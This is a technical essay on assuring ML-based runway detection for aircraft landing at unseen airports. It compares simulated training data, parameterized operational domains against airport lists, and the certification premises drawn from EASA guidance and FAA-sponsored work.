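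Hardly anyone has tested a runway detector on invented airports. The closest system is a simulator for developing camera-based navigation, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PASS*. It builds each runway from stored parameters, including dimensions, surface appearance and markings, which they modeled on Annex 14. A user can create a new configuration by changing the runway and its stored description together, so the simulator has much of what a generator of invented airports needs. But the paper's dataset reproduces six runways at real airports, with only one in a desert and one in mountains. If a detector did badly on the desert runway, nobody could tell whether the desert or something else about that airport caused it.

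Scene-description languages can handle the random draws. In Scenic, for example, a developer lists what a scene may contain and gives each property a range or a probability distribution, and the software draws scenes to match. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used Scenic with X-Plane to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway's centerline. They varied the aircraft's position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, but always used the same runway. Lindén, Burresi and colleagues, in *Enhancing Drone Surveillance with NeRF*, used Scenic to place drones in ready-made virtual towns. They left custom-built maps for later because these require several more steps.

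Domain randomization makes training scenes as varied as possible rather than realistic, in the hope that the network will treat real images as one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an object detector trained with only unrealistic, randomly generated textures. In *CAD2RL* (2016), a network trained to detect obstacles in hallways with random textures and lighting worked better in the real world than one trained on more realistic hallways.

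More recent work covers related problems but not runways. *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images* (2025) applies randomization to a camera inspecting a parked aircraft, and *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) uses generated cities to train drones to find somewhere to land. For runways, a developer would have to choose carefully what to randomize. Random ground colors should make a detector rely less on the landscape, but random threshold markings would train it to ignore the stripes.

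### Training on simulator airports

The evidence so far comes from copies of real airports. In an early study, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, generated X-Plane images of approaches to Lisbon from positions that real aircraft had broadcast. They compared three ways of choosing camera positions:

- fitting smooth curves to the average position and its spread at each distance, then drawing from normal distributions
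- doing the same separately for each nautical mile
- shifting recorded positions at random within a box 40 m across.

The researchers trained one detector on 8,000 images from each of the three methods and a fourth on the recorded positions unchanged. All four performed about equally well at Lisbon. The researchers then tested the detectors trained on shifted and unchanged positions, varying one condition at a time. Clouds, time of day and the aircraft's attitude had moderate effects. Moving to Paris-Orly reduced accuracy sharply, and at Hamad International Airport in Qatar it fell to a fraction of its value at Lisbon. The comparison shows that varying the airport matters far more than refining the flight paths, although a detector trained at only one airport will naturally perform worse at others.

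Lindén and colleagues also tried training on simulated images before real ones, which came from ten landing videos at Stockholm Skavsta. The average score rose from 78.5 to 79.5, but the increase was not statistically significant. They expected a larger gain at a runway absent from the real training data, but could not test this because all their videos came from one airport.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, carried out such a test at Airbus and the University of Toulouse. They had real images from 27 American airports and generated images of 207 airports worldwide in X-Plane 12. They trained the same type of detector on five mixtures:

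- **Real:** 1,000 real images from 19 airports.
- **Simulated:** 10,000 simulated images from 199 airports.
- **Random mix:** both sets together, sampled at random.
- **Equal mix:** both sets, with equal numbers of real and simulated images at each training step.
- **Aligned mix:** the equal mix, with a penalty during training if the network represented real and simulated runways differently.

They tested each detector on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime real images from the other eight airports, which did not appear in any training set. In a second round, half of the simulated training images but none of the real ones were night scenes. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how closely the predicted boxes match the labels.

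| Training mixture | Day, no night images in training | Day, simulated night images in training | Night, simulated night images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (no simulated images) | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Random mix | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Equal mix | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Aligned mix | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

By day, the detector trained only on simulated images did as well on real runways as the one trained on real images. However, it needed ten times as many images and ten times as many airports, and the study doesn't separate the effect of more images from that of more airports. Chigot and colleagues suggest that it also benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs. Combining real and simulated images was clearly better than using either alone.

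The night results are the closest parallel to an empty cell, because the real training data contained no night images. Simulation nearly tripled the night score, but it remained more than 20 points below the daytime score for the mixtures. Small differences between the mixtures mean little with only eight test airports. The labels on the real images came from GPS positions and may contain errors, which could lower the score of a correct detection.

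All the test images were real, so the study supports using simulated airports for training. An applicant who wants to use them for testing needs to know whether a detector makes the same errors at a simulated airport as at the real one, which Chigot and colleagues did not measure.

### Changing the image source in LARD v2

Bougacha and colleagues tested how much the choice of rendering tool matters. They trained eleven detectors of the same design: five on a single image source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The test images came from all five sources and showed only airports that were not in the training images.

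| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| All five sources | Best average score |
| Four sources | None beat all five on average, but all came fairly close |
| Google Earth Studio only | Best of the single sources |
| ArcGIS only or Bing Maps only | Fairly good on each other's images, weaker on Google Earth Studio and Flight Simulator |
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane images, poor on all others |

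The detector trained on X-Plane images worked on unfamiliar airports rendered in X-Plane but did badly on other renderings of the same airports. Bougacha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures. A detector trained on Google Earth Studio images transferred best, possibly because Google Earth Studio combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings.

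This doesn't contradict the Airbus result, where training on X-Plane images alone matched training on real images. The real dataset had 1,000 similar images from 19 airports, so it was a weak baseline. The LARD v2 comparison also contained no real test images, so it measures the gaps between renderers, not the gap between rendered and real images.

### From a generated airport to a real one

An applicant might generate 2,995 airports from the permitted parameter values, test a detector at all of them and find no failures. The zero-failure bound would then put the share of failing airports below 0.1%, but only among airports that the same program could produce. To extend the result to real airports, the applicant has to account for two differences. For a real airport j with parameter values θ, the error rate is

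r_j = s(θ) + m_j + b_j

where s(θ) is the error rate at generated airports with those values, m_j is the effect of features that the generator leaves out, and b_j is the effect of replacing rendered images with real ones. If the parameter list is sufficient, m_j is zero. Generating more airports gives a better estimate of s(θ) but no information about m_j or b_j.

Generated scenes are especially useful for finding causes because a developer can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in X-Plane, and it reached the centerline and stayed close to it in only 55% of runs. It performed unexpectedly poorly on clear afternoons. They noticed that the aircraft's shadow crossed the image at those times, and when they repeated the runs without shadows, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. A flight test could not have removed the shadow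 while keeping the sunlight. They had also initially included a tire mark as a parameter, but dropped it because it had a negligible effect on this network.

The simulated aircraft using TaxiNet also veered off the runway about 1,450 m along it, where another runway crosses and obscures the markings. Intersections were not among the parameters, but the researchers found this failure because the simulator's designers had copied a real airport that has one. A program that generates only single, uncrossed runways would never have revealed the problem, because generated airports contain only what their programmers put in. Copies of real airports can therefore expose factors that nobody thought of.

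A parameter setting can also fail to change the image as intended. Fremont and colleagues observed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%. A developer who counted settings without checking the images would have recorded coverage of light rain that no image showed. Lindén and colleagues had to abandon rain because the wet scenes had incorrect textures.

Rendering can hide a detector's errors, for example if every generated stripe has crisp edges and real ones are ragged. It can also cause errors. Some of the satellite renderings that Bougacha and colleagues discarded had runways that rose and fell every few tens of meters, and a detector that failed on those might have worked well at the real airport.

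### Connecting generated results to real airports

Using several generators helps prevent dependence on the quirks of any one. In LARD v2, detectors trained on four sources performed nearly as well as the detector trained on five, even on images from the source they had not seen. This gives some hope that they would also work on camera images. But ArcGIS and Bing Maps produce similar images, so leaving out one of them is an easy test. Comparing generators also can't reveal features that they all omit, such as worn paint.

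Developers can also compare rendered images with real ones directly. Cappi and colleagues include a suitable image source among their data quality requirements, and show a frame from a real landing beside two synthetic copies whose surroundings look very similar. Zhu and colleagues tried to measure similarity using 469 real and 404 simulated images that did not show matching scenes. A simulated image passed if a general-purpose vision network placed it closer to real images of its own kind of surroundings than to real images of at least two of the three other kinds. In five selected runs, 90% to 95% passed.

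The test is lenient because an image ranked at random among the four kinds would pass about half the time. Coastal images from the middle of the approach did no better than random ranking in four of the five runs. Even a perfect score would show only that simulated deserts resemble real deserts more than they resemble cities, not that a runway detector makes the same errors on simulated and real deserts. Zhu and colleagues say that the score is not a safety threshold and that simulation does not replace validation with real flights.

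The most informative check compares synthetic and real images of the same airports. In one task from Ducoffe and colleagues, a detector trains on synthetic images of certain runways and then has to find those runways in real footage. Because the runways are familiar, a drop in performance points to the difference between rendered and real images. An applicant could also compare three sets of images of an airport absent from training, all with the same camera positions and light: images of a copy that the generator builds from the parameter values alone, images of a detailed copy built from satellite imagery, and real images. The error rates in this table are invented.

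| Parameter copy | Detailed copy | Real images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | Neither difference matters at this airport |
| 1% | 6% | 6% | The parameters omit something that affects the detector |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | Rendering hides errors, or both copies omit the same feature |
| 6% | 6% | 1% | Rendering creates errors |

Comparing the parameter copy with the detailed copy estimates m_j, and comparing the detailed copy with real images estimates b_j. The applicant would need to fly to far fewer airports than it generated, but each matched airport still counts as only one observation. If all three versions agreed at 27 randomly chosen airports, up to 10.5% of airports could still show a disagreement. A cell with no real runway can't be matched, so the applicant has to assume the generator is as accurate there as in neighboring cells.

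## The argument that an unseen airport is covered, premise by premise

An applicant with suitable parameters, data and test results still has to draw a conclusion about an airport from which nobody has images. The full argument has six premises:

1. **Correct values.** Someone has measured the airport's parameters correctly, and all of them are within the permitted ranges.
2. **Sufficient list.** Once the parameter values are known, knowing which airport it is tells nothing more about the detector's error.
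3. **Supported combination.** The data support this combination of values, and not only each value separately.
4. **Representative sample.** The airports in the data represent those where operators will use the system.
5. **Adequate performance.** Tests show, with a stated confidence, that the detector meets its requirement in this part of the ODD.
6. **Noticed departures.** If one of these conditions fails, the system, the pilot or the operator notices before it causes harm.

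If all six hold, the applicant can conclude that the system is acceptably safe to use at that airport.

A sufficient list of airport parameters and a representative sample of airports can partly replace each other. If the list is exactly sufficient, all airports with the same parameter values have the same error rate, so a result at one applies to the others, however the applicant chose them. If the sample is random, the applicant can put an upper limit on the share of airports that fail without knowing which properties matter. This conclusion is weaker, because even if at most 2.3% of airports fail, for example, the new airport could be one of them.

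### Correct values

The best evidence is a recent survey of each runway end, marked with its date. The surveyor can take the approach slope from a chart and the markings and surroundings from an aerial photograph, but someone at the airport has to judge the condition of the paint. Published records alone are weaker evidence because they can be incomplete or out of date.

A pilot may be unable to tell from the display that a runway value in the database is wrong. The Daedalean display draws the runway edges found by the network over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues note that if this outline fits the runway and the runway data in the database are correct, the calculated position must be correct. If the runway width in the database is wrong, as at Vero Beach, the outline can fit perfectly while the calculated distance is wrong.

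The applicant can reply that a runway's width has a true value, which a second measurement can confirm. This is a good answer for width and slope, but it doesn't work for a condition such as "fairly maintained" until the applicant defines it in measurable terms.

### A sufficient list

An applicant can compare errors at unseen airports that share the same parameter values, or edit suspected factors out of images. A more demanding test is to predict the error rate at each new airport from its parameters before anyone flies there. Suppose the applicant does this for 30 airports, giving each a range that should contain the measured rate 90% of the time. About three ranges should miss. Eight or more would miss by chance less than 1% of the time, so that result would show that the parameter list is insufficient or that the applicant has misjudged the parameters' effects.

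However, none of this evidence comes from the unvisited airports that the premise is about. A rare feature may be absent from every airport in the tests.

The applicant doesn't need the list to be exactly sufficient, though, as long as unlisted differences very rarely push the error rate above the limit. Successful predictions at varied airports are reasonable support for this when the differences are ordinary, such as the age of the asphalt. They are much weaker support for something like the bridged river that Daedalean's system tracked as a runway, because 30 successful predictions provide little evidence about a feature found at one airport in a thousand.

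### A supported combination

The most direct support for a combination of parameter values is test results from several airports that have it. Results from airports that share most of the values can also help, as can a physical reason to expect the system to perform as it did in testing, such as an approach slope that lies between two slopes the applicant has tested.

Support for each value separately is not enough, as the low contrast of concrete runways in the desert shows.

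The applicant can make the premise true by excluding unsupported combinations from the ODD, but this may remove much of the domain. If the applicant kept only the cells of the example domain that contain one of LARD v2's 260 airports, at most 260 of the 864 cells would remain. The ODD would still include unseen airports in those cells, so it would be more useful than a list of the 260 airports.

### A representative sample

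A random draw from a register of airports, by a team other than the developers, would support this premise. But the register lists airports where operators could use the system, and approval may change where they do use it. A pilot who has landing guidance may accept as an alternate a small, unfamiliar field they would otherwise have avoided. A system first sold to flying schools near large cities may later sell mostly in mountainous regions.

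The applicant can't predict all of this, but it can report results separately for different groups of airports. The regulator can then recalculate the overall risk without new tests when the pattern of use changes. If the applicant tested no airports in a group, the regulator has no results to use for that group, and the group should stay outside the ODD.

### Adequate performance

The applicant first has to say what the detector must achieve. Balduzzi and colleagues list quantities that system requirements should limit, including:

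- the number of false detections per flight hour
- the chance of missing a visible runway for longer than a set time
- the error in the calculated position at each stage of the approach
- the chance that the output stays marked as valid when the error is too large.

They do not give target values, so the applicant would have to set them and then report results for each airport, using only airports not used in training.

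A strong overall result provides little evidence about a particular kind of airport, such as desert airports, if the tests included only a few of them. A hierarchical model can reduce the uncertainty for desert airports if they follow the same pattern as the others. That assumption is reasonable for runway width but risky for the contrast between the runway and the ground, because deserts are exceptional in that respect.

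### Noticed departures

The applicant can support this premise by testing a runtime monitor on images from outside the ODD and by measuring how often pilots notice wrong guidance in time.

A monitor may fail for the same reason as the detector. Daedalean's runway extractor was overconfident on unfamiliar runways, and a monitor that checks parameter values won't flag a factor missing from the parameter list.

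Having a pilot watch in daylight is a good answer to this objection, because the pilot's view of the runway doesn't depend on the network. The pilot can see if the outline on the display lies along a taxiway. This check doesn't help with a wrong runway width or when no pilot is watching.

Detecting a departure from the defined conditions is also useful only if the aircraft can then respond safely. On an approach, it can usually go around. After touchdown, it is moving fast along the runway, and a system that correctly recognizes the runway as unfamiliar and stops steering may cause an accident.

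### How the premises compare with the guidance

EASA's objectives don't mention airports, which is unsurprising because EASA wrote them for every field of aviation it regulates. The objectives do address parts of all six premises.

| Premise | What EASA addresses | What it leaves implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | The applicant defines the parameters and their ranges (DA-03) | Who measures them at each airport, and how often |
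| Sufficient list | Experts review whether the parameters are complete (DA-07) | That differences in error between airports can test the list |
| Supported combination | The applicant verifies completeness (DM-07), and the means of compliance for LM-16 mention pairs of parameters | How many airports a combination needs |
| Representative sample | The data should have a distribution similar to that in operation (DA-04, DM-07) | Whether to count images, landings or airports |
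| Adequate performance | The applicant states and verifies generalization bounds (LM-04, LM-14) | That images of one airport are not independent evidence about others |
| Noticed departures | Developers manage novelties, and separate chapters deal with failure management and safety risk mitigation | How anyone would recognize a factor missing from the parameters |

An applicant could therefore satisfy the wording of every objective in the table with data from a few airports, if its own data quality requirements allowed it. This most affects the premise that the list of parameters is sufficient. If the experts miss a factor, the developers will divide the data by the wrong parameters, and the completeness check will count the wrong combinations.

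### The rival argument for an airport list

An applicant who proposes an airport list can make a shorter argument for each airport on it:

1. Tests at this airport show, with a stated confidence, that the detector meets its requirement in the permitted poses and weather.
2. The airport still looks as it did when the applicant tested it.
3. If either condition fails, someone notices before it causes harm.

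Testing the detector at each airport removes the need for a sufficient list of airport parameters, a supported combination of them or a representative sample of airports, because the tests include whatever the detector relies on there.

Approving airports by list still requires that performance be adequate and that departures from the approved conditions be noticed. It also requires some correct values, because the software uses the runway width whether or not the airport is on a list, and a representative sample of conditions at the airport. Given how long errors persisted in the Daedalean data, collecting the 300 or so independent images needed to show an error rate below 1% would take roughly ten approaches. Ten approaches on one sunny morning would not test the system in low winter sun or on wet pavement.

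The premise that the airport still looks the same is harder to establish than it seems, because no airport looks exactly the same from one month to the next. To decide which changes require a new test, someone has to know which features affect the detector. New threshold paint is an obvious example, but a new solar farm beside the runway or a season's buildup of tire rubber may also matter. So an applicant who avoids asking which differences between airports matter still has to answer a similar question about changes at one airport.

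The second question is easier because the terrain, the runway's dimensions and the taxiway layout usually stay the same, which leaves the applicant fewer possible causes of error to consider. The applicant can also test again whenever it is unsure. But a longer list needs more retesting. If one airport in 20 changes noticeably each year, a list of 40 needs about two new tests a year and a list of 5,000 needs 250.

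### One airport under both arguments

A hypothetical desert airfield falls within the example domain. It has a concrete runway with threshold stripes and edge lights, and a 4° approach slope. The applicant has tested the detector at 130 randomly chosen airports that were absent from training, and it failed at none of them. Each of the desert airfield's parameter values occurs at at least one of those airports.

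| Value | Test airports with this value | Share of such airports that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes, no aiming-point markings | 40 | 7% |
| Edge lights only | 45 | 6% |
| Concrete | 28 | 10% |
| Desert | 9 | 28% |
| Slope above 3.5° to 4.5° | 12 | 22% |
| All five together | 0 | No limit |

Nine of the ten pairs of values also occur somewhere in the data. The missing pair is concrete and desert.

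A surveyor can confirm the airfield's values, so the first premise holds. Even if comparisons at other airports have revealed no missing parameter, the argument fails because the data don't support this combination of runway surface and sand. With the reflectances used earlier, the contrast between the runway and the sand is only 0.07, far lower than for any other combination of surface and land in the data.

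The likely and serious error is that the detector chooses an asphalt taxiway beside the runway, because the taxiway would have a contrast of 0.6 and stand out much more clearly than the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the match with the runway database to restrict false detections to objects close to a real runway, but a parallel taxiway is such an object. A pilot would probably see that the outline was in the wrong place, but an automatic landing system might have no other way to detect the error.

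With an airport list, the airfield is outside the ODD. The applicant can fly ten approaches there in varied light and add it if the detector does well, without explaining why the low contrast caused no trouble. But the result applies only to this airfield, so the applicant must fly another ten approaches to add the next concrete runway in a desert.

Under a parameterized ODD, the same flights would be more useful. They would provide the first evidence about concrete runways in the desert, and that evidence would also apply to similar airfields to the extent that the parameter list is sufficient. One airfield is weak evidence about the others, so the applicant should test several before adding the combination to the ODD.

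The argument would be stronger if all ten pairs of values occurred in the data and only the full combination of five was missing. It would still need support from successful predictions at other airports with untested combinations.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

An assurance case presents an argument of this kind to a regulator. It states a main claim, the premises that support it and the evidence for each premise. Paul and colleagues develop a general form for neural networks in their 2026 GE Aerospace report for the FAA. They use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. A product needs all three:

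- **Intent:** the written definition of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) first applied the approach to a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply, where a failure would have only minor consequences. The 2026 report applies it to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centerline after touchdown, where a failure could be catastrophic.

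The six premises fit this structure fairly well. The premise that the parameter list is sufficient belongs mainly to intent, because an ODD that omits a relevant parameter is incomplete. Intent also requires suitable training data, which means supported combinations and a representative sample. Correctness includes adequate performance, which the applicant has to show on data the developers have not used. The premise that the parameter values are correct is mostly part of the background, since the argument covers only the network and the filter that screens its inputs. Applicants can use existing standards for the other software and hardware.

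Innocuity is the hardest to apply. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find code that no requirement calls for and have it removed, but nobody can point to the part of a network that responds to a pale roof beside the runway. Paul and colleagues therefore count any network behavior that could contribute to a system failure as a failure condition, even an ordinary error on a normal image. The applicant must mitigate each identified condition, including noticed departures, through requirements on the network component or on the equipment that uses its output.

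Foreseeable operating conditions cover "all known normal and abnormal conditions" in which people use the system. Paul and colleagues want customers, engineers and regulators to agree on them at several levels of detail. A steep approach in the desert is a known condition, but an airport feature that nobody has linked to the detector's errors is not. A system could therefore satisfy the definition of correctness and still fail because of such a feature.

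They also require the applicant to argue for all three properties in the same context. This is useful for an unseen airport because the applicant can't claim under intent that the system is for any runway with threshold stripes and then establish correctness only for forty named runways.

### The runway-alignment example

Paul and colleagues used an existing public dataset and network for their example. The main network's 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images all show runway 04 at Grant County International Airport in the X-Plane 11 simulator. A simulated camera on the right wing recorded them in four kinds of light. The example requirements do not restrict the system to that runway.

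The researchers compare the main network, which was trained in all four kinds of light, with networks trained in only one. The table gives the error on test images. This error combines squared errors in position and heading, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
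| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained on afternoon images had about twenty times the error at night on the same runway. Paul and colleagues conclude that the main network can generalize across different light conditions. But all four conditions were in its training data, so the results don't show how it would perform in a fifth condition or on another runway. The test set covers only one airport, so even if the network passed there, it could fail at up to 95% of others.

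The example also has gaps in intent. Its main requirement covers the angle to the centerline "during approach and landing phases", but the images show an aircraft moving along the runway. They also show the view from only one wing, although the proposed design has three cameras.

Each of the three cameras has its own network so that the flight management system can detect errors. The system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would help if the networks made unrelated errors. At an unfamiliar airport, however, all three would receive images of the same unusual markings and could make the same mistake. Their results would then agree, and the system would not announce a failure.

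The input filter might reject the unfamiliar images instead, but that doesn't make the aircraft safe, because the hazard assessment classes the loss of steering data from all three units as catastrophic too. Unless the aircraft has another way to steer, someone has to establish before landing that the runway is covered.

None of this does much to weaken the structure of the argument, which the example was meant to illustrate. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter and how to test whether a dataset is representative when conditions are complex. An applicant would have to answer both questions to use their structure for an unseen airport.

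### A check before release

In one intermediate scheme, an airport is eligible if it falls within the parameters, but pilots may use the system there only after a successful check at that airport. Daedalean's onboard runway database could become a list of the airports approved this way if every new entry required a test at the runway.

The value of a check depends on how often the system goes wrong at a failing airport. The table shows the chance that at least one of the check approaches reveals the problem, assuming that errors on different approaches are independent.

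| Check approaches | Wrong guidance on 20% of approaches | On 5% | On 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 79% | 26% |

A short check is therefore good at finding severe failures but can easily miss mild ones. It complements the evidence for the parameters, which is weakest for rare, severe failures. Suppose tests at about 300 random airports have shown that no more than 1% of eligible airports fail, and suppose the system gives wrong guidance on one in five approaches at a failing airport. Ten check approaches at each airport would reduce the share of failing airports among those released to about 0.1%. Showing this with a random sample alone would take about 3,000 airports.

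The check also needs something to compare the guidance with. During the Florida flights, Balduzzi and colleagues had nothing more precise than GPS data, which they assumed had an uncertainty of 10 m. An aircraft on a typical 3° path is about 45 m above the runway when the system's guidance ends, so 10 m is more than a fifth of its height. A check with the same equipment would detect that the system had outlined the wrong strip of pavement, but it could miss a smaller error in height.

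Ordinary flights could supply many of the approaches. Pilots could land by eye at eligible airports while the system recorded its guidance without displaying it. Busy airports would soon have enough recorded approaches, but a quiet airport that a pilot might need to divert to would probably be among the last to qualify.

### A list with a fixed admission test

The regulator could instead approve an admission test once and let the developer add every airport that passes. This would avoid a full new approval for each airport, but EASA would have to agree, because under its guidance a move to another airport counts as a change of installation and requires repeating much of the verification.

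The rules for repeating the test matter as much as its difficulty. An airport where the system gives wrong guidance on one approach in five has an 11% chance of passing a ten-approach test. If the developer may take the test five times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 43%. The approved procedure should therefore count every attempt and require an explanation of any failure before another attempt.

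It also has to specify the version of the network. Developers will want to train on images from each new airport, but a retrained network may behave differently at airports already on the list. They could keep images from every listed airport and test each new version on all of them, which requires computing time but no flights.

A growing list also provides evidence for a later parameterized ODD. Each admission test shows whether the parameters predicted the result at an unseen airport, as long as the developers make the prediction before the test and record failures. The airports would not be a random sample, because customers would ask for the ones they use. But a regulator might find a record of several hundred successful predictions more convincing than an expert review of the parameter list.

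### Pilot advice and full autonomy

Another compromise is to use airport parameters only for functions whose failure would do limited harm. Balduzzi and colleagues assign each function of the Daedalean system a development assurance level, with A being the most demanding. They include full autonomy only as an example, since it was outside their project's scope.

| Function | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
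|---|---|---|
| Detecting a runway | D | D |
| Providing landing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

The network and its errors may be the same with a pilot as in an autonomous aircraft, but the levels differ because of what happens after an error. If the guidance disappears without a warning, a pilot soon notices and lands by eye, so the failure is minor. Balduzzi and colleagues class the same loss as hazardous in an autonomous aircraft, even though they expect the autopilot to hold its attitude or altitude and break off the approach. Wrong guidance without a warning rises from major with a pilot to catastrophic in an autonomous aircraft.

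Suppose the system fails at one of 10,000 airports, where it gives wrong guidance on one landing in five. If all the airports have equal traffic, the guidance is wrong on one landing in 50,000. A random sample of 3,000 airports would miss the failing one 70% of the time. If the system only advises pilots, a regulator might accept this risk, because pilots in daylight would correct most of the errors. For full autonomy, the applicant has to find that airport or add something that catches the error.

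Balduzzi and colleagues therefore say that an autonomous system needs an independent monitor or cross-check. If that check caught 999 of every 1,000 errors, the rate in this example would fall to one in 50 million landings. Satellite navigation is a natural candidate because it doesn't depend on what the airport looks like. But one purpose of the Daedalean system is to guide aircraft when satellite navigation has failed or someone is interfering with it. The cross-check would then be missing when the aircraft most needed it.

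As autonomy increases, the argument has to rely more on the premise that departures from the defined conditions will be noticed, but the pilot who made that premise plausible is no longer there. A list with tests at every airport is easier to defend here, although ten approaches per airport would be far too few to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely. An applicant would also struggle to get such a system approved in Europe for now, because EASA does not initially accept learned components at levels A or B and has left advanced automation to a later document.

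The same aircraft could use different boundaries for different functions. It might highlight runways at any airport within the permitted parameters, give guidance only at airports where someone has done a release check, and land by itself only at a short list of thoroughly tested airports. The table seems to support this, because detection stays at level D even in an autonomous aircraft.

That rating may be too low for unseen airports, however. For the autonomous version, Balduzzi and colleagues consider only the loss of runway detection, not the detection of something that isn't a runway. Yet they list locking on to such an object as a possible cause of wrong guidance in the advisory version. If a level D detector mistakes the taxiway for the runway, guidance software built to level A will calculate a precise path to the taxiway.
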